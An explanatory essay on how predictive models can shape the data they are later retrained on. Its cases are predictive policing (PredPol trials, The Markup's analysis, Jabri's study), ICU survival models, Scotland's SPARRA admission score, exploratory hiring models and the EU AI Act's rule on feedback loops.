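A bank that charges extra interest to people its model rates as likely to default can test whether the interest itself causes defaults. To do so, it needs to compare these borrowers with similar people whom the prediction didn't affect. The most reliable method is *randomised deployment*, in which chance decides where the bank acts on the model. The bank could pick half of the group at random and lend to them on ordinary terms. If 30 per cent of the people paying extra interest default and only 20 per cent of the others do, the interest probably caused the difference, provided there are several hundred people in each half. With 50 in each, a gap of that size could easily be chance. In a hospital, a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may start to treat the rest differently too, so researchers randomise whole wards or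 hospitals instead.

An organisation that already uses its model everywhere can still hold out a small random share of cases. The model makes a prediction for each, but the staff never see it. The outcomes show how accurate the model is when it has no influence, and they provide clean data for retraining. But people in the held-out group lose whatever benefit the model brings.

Without a randomised experiment, researchers can look for circumstances that happen to approximate one. Suppose loan applicants go to whichever officer is free. One officer approves 50 of 100 applicants, and 48 repay. A more lenient colleague approves 60 of 100, and 55 repay. The two sets of applicants should be alike, so the lenient officer's ten extra borrowers are roughly the people the strict one would have refused, and about seven of them repaid. Researchers can use this comparison to estimate repayment among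 borderline applicants, but not among those whom both officers refuse. A sudden change in an organisation's software can allow a similar comparison.

All these designs can show that a prediction changed an outcome. A feedback loop is complete only if the changed outcome also enters the training data and changes the next model's predictions.

### Patrol maps in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department started each shift with a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had spare time. On randomly selected days, PredPol's algorithm, which was based on earthquake models, chose the boxes, and on the other days a police analyst did. The officers weren't told that there were two kinds of map. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested whether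 the algorithm reduced crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the same trial to examine whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. Brantingham and Mohler had founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the answer.

The next table gives the number of Black, Latino and white people arrested in each division, and the share who were Black or Latino. The figures for North Hollywood are adjusted for its fewer days with the algorithm's map.

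| Division | Arrests, analyst's map | Black or Latino | Arrests, algorithm's map | Black or Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 | 80.4% | 1,092 | 80.0% |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 | 72.4% | 1,531 | 72.4% |
| Southwest | 2,840 | 96.1% | 2,702 | 97.3% |

The shares hardly differ. If the choice of map made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 70 per cent of the time.

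Officers made 169 arrests inside the boxes on days with the analyst's map and 326 on days with the algorithm's. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's boxes being in places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions, and in Foothill they fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent. But this comparison works only if patrols don't affect how many crimes get recorded. If officers record more offences in a box because they are patrolling it, arrests and recorded crimes both rise, and the ratio hides the effect.

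Arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 82 to 182, of Latino people from 67 to 112, and of white people from 20 to 32. A test that allows for differences between the divisions can't distinguish the variation by race in these increases from chance, but with fewer than 500 arrests, it could have missed a moderate effect.

The trial measured a map's effect well on the day officers used it, but it was badly suited to finding a feedback loop. The department chose the map at random each day, and crimes recorded under either map became part of the history available to both the algorithm and the analyst. If patrols had gradually distorted that history, they would have distorted both maps, and the comparison would have missed it. The forecasts also covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which the police mostly hear about from victims. Brantingham and colleagues think there may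 be reason for pessimism if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences instead.

Brantingham and colleagues also looked only at arrests. Officers might have stopped and questioned more people without arresting them, although the researchers consider this unlikely. The trial compared the algorithm with an analyst who was also trying to find high-crime areas, so it can't show whether either map was fair.

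### Where PredPol's predictions fell

The news site The Markup (2021), working with Gizmodo, examined 5.9 million crime predictions that PredPol had sent to 38 American police and sheriff's departments between 2018 and 2021, which reporters had found on an unsecured server. They matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the residents of the most-targeted 5 per cent of block groups in each jurisdiction with the jurisdiction's whole population.

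In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. In 28, the least-targeted areas had a higher proportion of white residents. The software also targeted poorer areas, often predicting crimes around public housing nearly every day. The pattern didn't hold in about ten places, partly because many of the boxes covered shopping-centre car parks or main roads in richer neighbourhoods.

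This doesn't contradict the Los Angeles trial, because the two studies compared different things. Suppose Black and Latino people make up 40 per cent of a city, but 60 per cent of the patrol boxes fall in their neighbourhoods whether an algorithm or an analyst draws the map. A reporter who compares the boxes with the city's population will find a large disparity, while a researcher who compares arrests under the two maps will find no difference. Together, the studies suggest that the algorithm perpetuated a disparity in policing without measurably adding to it.

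PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that some areas received more boxes because the people who lived there reported more crime. He also argued that victims' reports are an unbiased record, since anyone whose house is burgled is likely to call the police. But The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) cites federal surveys showing that victims reported only 40 per cent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. White victims of violence have also repeatedly been less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims. Reported crime could therefore exaggerate the difference between neighbourhoods even if patrols had no influence on what was reported. The reporters had no independent measure of crime in the 38 jurisdictions, so they couldn't tell how much of the targeting was excessive.

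A housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, shows how hard such records are to interpret. The software predicted about 2,900 crimes there in 29 months, compared with 154 in a mostly white area four miles away. The police had made 121 arrests at the complex in a similar period, and the department's deputy chief said that the algorithm used those incidents and emergency calls. This suggests a loop, but he also said that officers spent so much time there because of two police programmes aimed at the complex, not because of the forecasts.

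It isn't clear whether officers acted on PredPol's predictions. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show officers responding to less than 2 per cent of the predictions, though the records may be incomplete. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in targeted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. If officers ignore the predictions, the algorithm can keep reproducing an imbalance in the crime records without making it worse.

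### What a patrol does to the next forecast

A change to PredPol's settings in an American city of more than a million people gives better evidence of how patrols affect the records. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes the change without naming the city. Until November 2019, the city's daytime forecasts used car burglary, vehicle theft, robbery, assault and reports of gunfire. The police department then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which moved some of the forecast boxes. PredPol kept calculating the boxes under the old settings but no longer sent them to officers.

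Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received before the change with boxes they would have received afterward under the old settings. Both kinds had a high predicted risk, but only the first attracted extra patrols. Jabri also controlled for each box's recent crimes and fixed features of its location. A police official said the timing of the change was random, and officers were unlikely to notice it because the label on the maps stayed the same.

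Sending a box to officers changed what happened there:

- Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in a shift, or roughly 30 per cent. Crime didn't simply move next door, since it also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes.
- Reports of gunfire rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, which is as large as the usual number. People may be more willing to report shots when police are nearby, or the officers may hear the shots themselves.
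- Traffic incidents also seemed to rise, but this result was close to what chance could produce.

All the serious crimes and the gunfire reports counted towards later forecasts, so the patrols were both lowering and raising the model's future incident counts. If the algorithm gives each incident the same weight, the fall in serious crime outweighs the rise in gunfire reports, which would make a patrolled box look safer and send the police elsewhere. In their simulation of drug policing in Oakland, Lum and Isaac assumed instead that patrols would add 20 per cent to recorded crime. That may still be reasonable for drug offences, which police find by looking for them. A department that used traffic offences to direct its patrols might also create a self-reinforcing loop. The Markup found that many of the predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey, were for drink-driving and other traffic offences.

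Arrests changed differently from crime. When officers received a box, they arrested fewer white people for serious violence in and around it, but not clearly fewer Black people. Arrests in traffic incidents also shifted towards Black people. A model trained on arrests from these places would therefore learn a wider racial gap, while one trained on reported crime would learn a lower crime rate for the same places. Whether a policing loop corrects itself can depend on which of these records the developer uses.

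This working paper covers one city, and Jabri had no data on where police cars went. The increase in gunfire reports is indirect evidence that officers visited the boxes. Jabri also measured only how patrols changed the records, not how those changes affected the next forecasts.

### Predictive policing in 2026

Few police departments still buy software like PredPol as a separate product. Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to tell whether it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, later took over its clients. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield found that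 they almost never matched a reported crime.

Systems that rated people instead of places have done no better. Chicago's "heat list" scored residents on their risk of shooting someone or being shot, and by 2016 more than 280,000 had scores high enough to draw police attention. An evaluation by the research organisation RAND found that people on an early version of the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. If those arrests then raised people's later scores, the list could have helped produce the data used to justify its ratings, though the evaluation didn't test this. The city closed the programme in 2019. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places.

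Police still use prediction, but R Street describes a move towards larger products that combine forecasts with cameras, facial recognition and other data, often with less openness about how they work. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a report by 404 Media that the US Border Patrol analyses people's financial activity and passes the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Records of those stops could also become training data. Police find something only in the cars they search, so the records would be as one-sided as a bank's loan records.

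### A survival estimate of 9 per cent

In intensive care, a prediction can influence the outcome within hours. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts predictions of death, which can come true because doctors withdraw treatment, with predictions of readmission, which can prove wrong because staff prevent the readmission.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate the first kind with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. It can save lives, but it is expensive and can cause serious complications. Their example is hypothetical and doesn't describe a hospital that anyone studied:

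1. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to anyone with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model trained on its records from 2015 to 2020 gives 9 per cent to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant.
2. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like them.
3. The hospital retrains the model in 2025. It now gives such patients a 0 per cent chance, so they remain excluded.

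Like the retrained radiotherapy model, the second model may be perfectly accurate about untreated patients. If the technology improved enough to save a quarter of transplant patients, the hospital's records would still never contain a survivor, because the hospital has stopped using the technology on these patients. Balcarcel and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

They recommend randomised trials, but acknowledge that these can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Another option is to predict each patient's outcome under each treatment. A patient with incurable heart failure might have a 2 per cent chance of survival with or without ECMO, while a transplant patient might have a 2 per cent chance without it and 25 per cent with it. An ordinary model trained on untreated patients would give both of them 2 per cent, although ECMO would help the transplant patient.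 But to make the separate predictions, the developer needs records of similar patients who did get ECMO, and a hospital that strictly follows its cut-off stops producing them.

### Scotland's admission score

The developers of SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission), a risk score that doctors in Scotland were already using, had to deal with this kind of influence. SPARRA estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use it to decide who needs extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained version 4 on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already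 see and act on version 3.

Suppose 40 out of 100 people with a certain illness would normally need an emergency admission. Version 3 gives them a score of 40 per cent, their doctors arrange extra care, and only 25 are admitted. Version 4, trained on these records, puts the risk at 25 per cent, which is correct only if the extra care continues. If version 4 replaces version 3, doctors may decide these patients no longer need extra care, and admissions would go back up to 40.

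This loop weakens an accurate pattern instead of reinforcing it, but it can still harm disadvantaged people. Living in a deprived area raises a person's SPARRA score, and 20-year-olds in the most deprived areas have about the same hospital admission rate as 70-year-olds in the least deprived ones. If extra care reduces admissions in deprived areas, a new model could underestimate the need there and direct help elsewhere.

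Liley and colleagues couldn't measure the size of the effect because version 3 was available throughout Scotland, so there was no comparable group without it. Holding out a small group would have let them measure it. Ideally, they write, doctors would act on version 3 first and then on version 4, since version 4 was trained on what happened after doctors responded to version 3. They considered this impractical and proposed giving doctors the higher of the two scores.

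In the example, the patients keep their score of 40 per cent and their extra care. The combined score is slightly less accurate because it overestimates how many patients will be admitted once doctors have helped. Liley and colleagues accept this to avoid underestimating anyone's risk. But the method depends on the old score still being reasonable. If new treatments have made an illness less dangerous, patients with that illness will keep the higher score and continue to receive care that other patients now need more.

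Version 3's influence also complicates its comparison with version 4. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, version 4's group contained about 4,000 more who were later admitted or died. This suggests that version 4 is better at finding people at risk, but part of the gap may exist because doctors used version 3's scores to prevent some admissions in its group.

### Interviewing applicants the model is unsure about

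An employer's records, like a bank's, don't show how rejected applicants would have done. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman studied this problem using the recruitment records of a Fortune 500 company hiring for professional jobs. They built models to choose which applicants to interview, and counted a choice as successful if the company would go on to hire the person.

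The first, a standard model, picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty, a common solution to the bandit problem. Suppose the company has interviewed 1,000 people with one kind of background and hired 12 per cent of them, but has interviewed only 20 with another and hired two, or 10 per cent. The standard model ranks the first background higher. The typical chance error is about 1 percentage point for the first estimate and 7 points for the second. A model that adds one such error to each estimate therefore scores the first background at 13 and the second at 17, and ranks the second higher. If the company interviews 200 more people with the second background and still hires 10 per cent, the bonus shrinks to 2 points, and the second background's score falls to 12, below the first.

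Li and colleagues found that both models would have chosen interviewees who were more likely to be hired than those the company's own recruiters chose. The standard model would have selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the exploring model would have selected more. At this company, choosing better candidates therefore didn't require interviewing a less diverse group. The exploring model also learned faster when the researchers simulated a change in the quality of some applicants.

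This is the closest real data come to Komiyama and Noda's theory that employers can underestimate a group because they lack experience with it. But the company didn't use either model to choose anyone, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how rejected applicants would have done. They checked the estimates using differences in how many applicants each recruiter let through, as in the example of the loan officers. This check is most informative about borderline applicants, but a model that explores may also choose people whom nearly every recruiter would reject.

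The company also decides who is hired, so the model learns from its interviewers' judgments. If they were prejudiced against a group, the exploring model would select more people from that group for interviews, the interviewers would reject them, and the model would learn to stop selecting them. Exploration can correct an estimate that is wrong because there is too little data, but it can't correct for the interviewers' prejudice.

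### How much of a loop anyone has observed

None of these studies follows a working system through a complete loop, in which a model learns from records changed by its own predictions, or compares the resulting predictions with those it would otherwise have made. There is field evidence that past records carry social disparities into predictions, and Jabri provides evidence that acting on predictions can change later records. The evidence that the complete loop amplifies social bias, however, comes from theory, simulations and experiments.

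It is hard to get the data needed to judge how common such loops are. The Markup's reporters made more than 100 requests to 43 agencies, but only two departments supplied any records of how officers had responded to the predictions, and one department's records covered just two days. There is also little good evidence on whether forecasting where crime will happen reduces it. R Street cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies and found only six that met its strongest standard.

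A direct test would need to run for several rounds of retraining. A police force could randomly assign some districts to follow a model's forecasts and others to patrol as before, and keep those assignments for a few years instead of redrawing them each day. It would then train one copy of the model on records from each group of districts and compare the two copies' forecasts for the same places. A survey of victims in both groups would show whether any difference came from crime itself or only from what the police had recorded. The districts would have to be far enough apart that patrols in one did not affect crime in another.

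### A legal duty to address feedback loops

The evidence on these loops is incomplete, but the EU's AI Act will require some developers to deal with them. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they come into use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

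The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

The phrase "continue to learn" in Article 15's rule on feedback loops fits a model that updates itself continuously better than one like SPARRA's version 3, which stayed fixed for a decade while its scores influenced the data for its successor. Scotland is outside the EU, but developers there and elsewhere often replace models in this way. If regulators read the phrase narrowly, a company could argue that each fixed version is a separate system and that the rule doesn't apply. The article also doesn't prescribe a test for whether a loop exists, and a developer who keeps no held-out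 cases may have no way to tell whether its measures against loops have worked.
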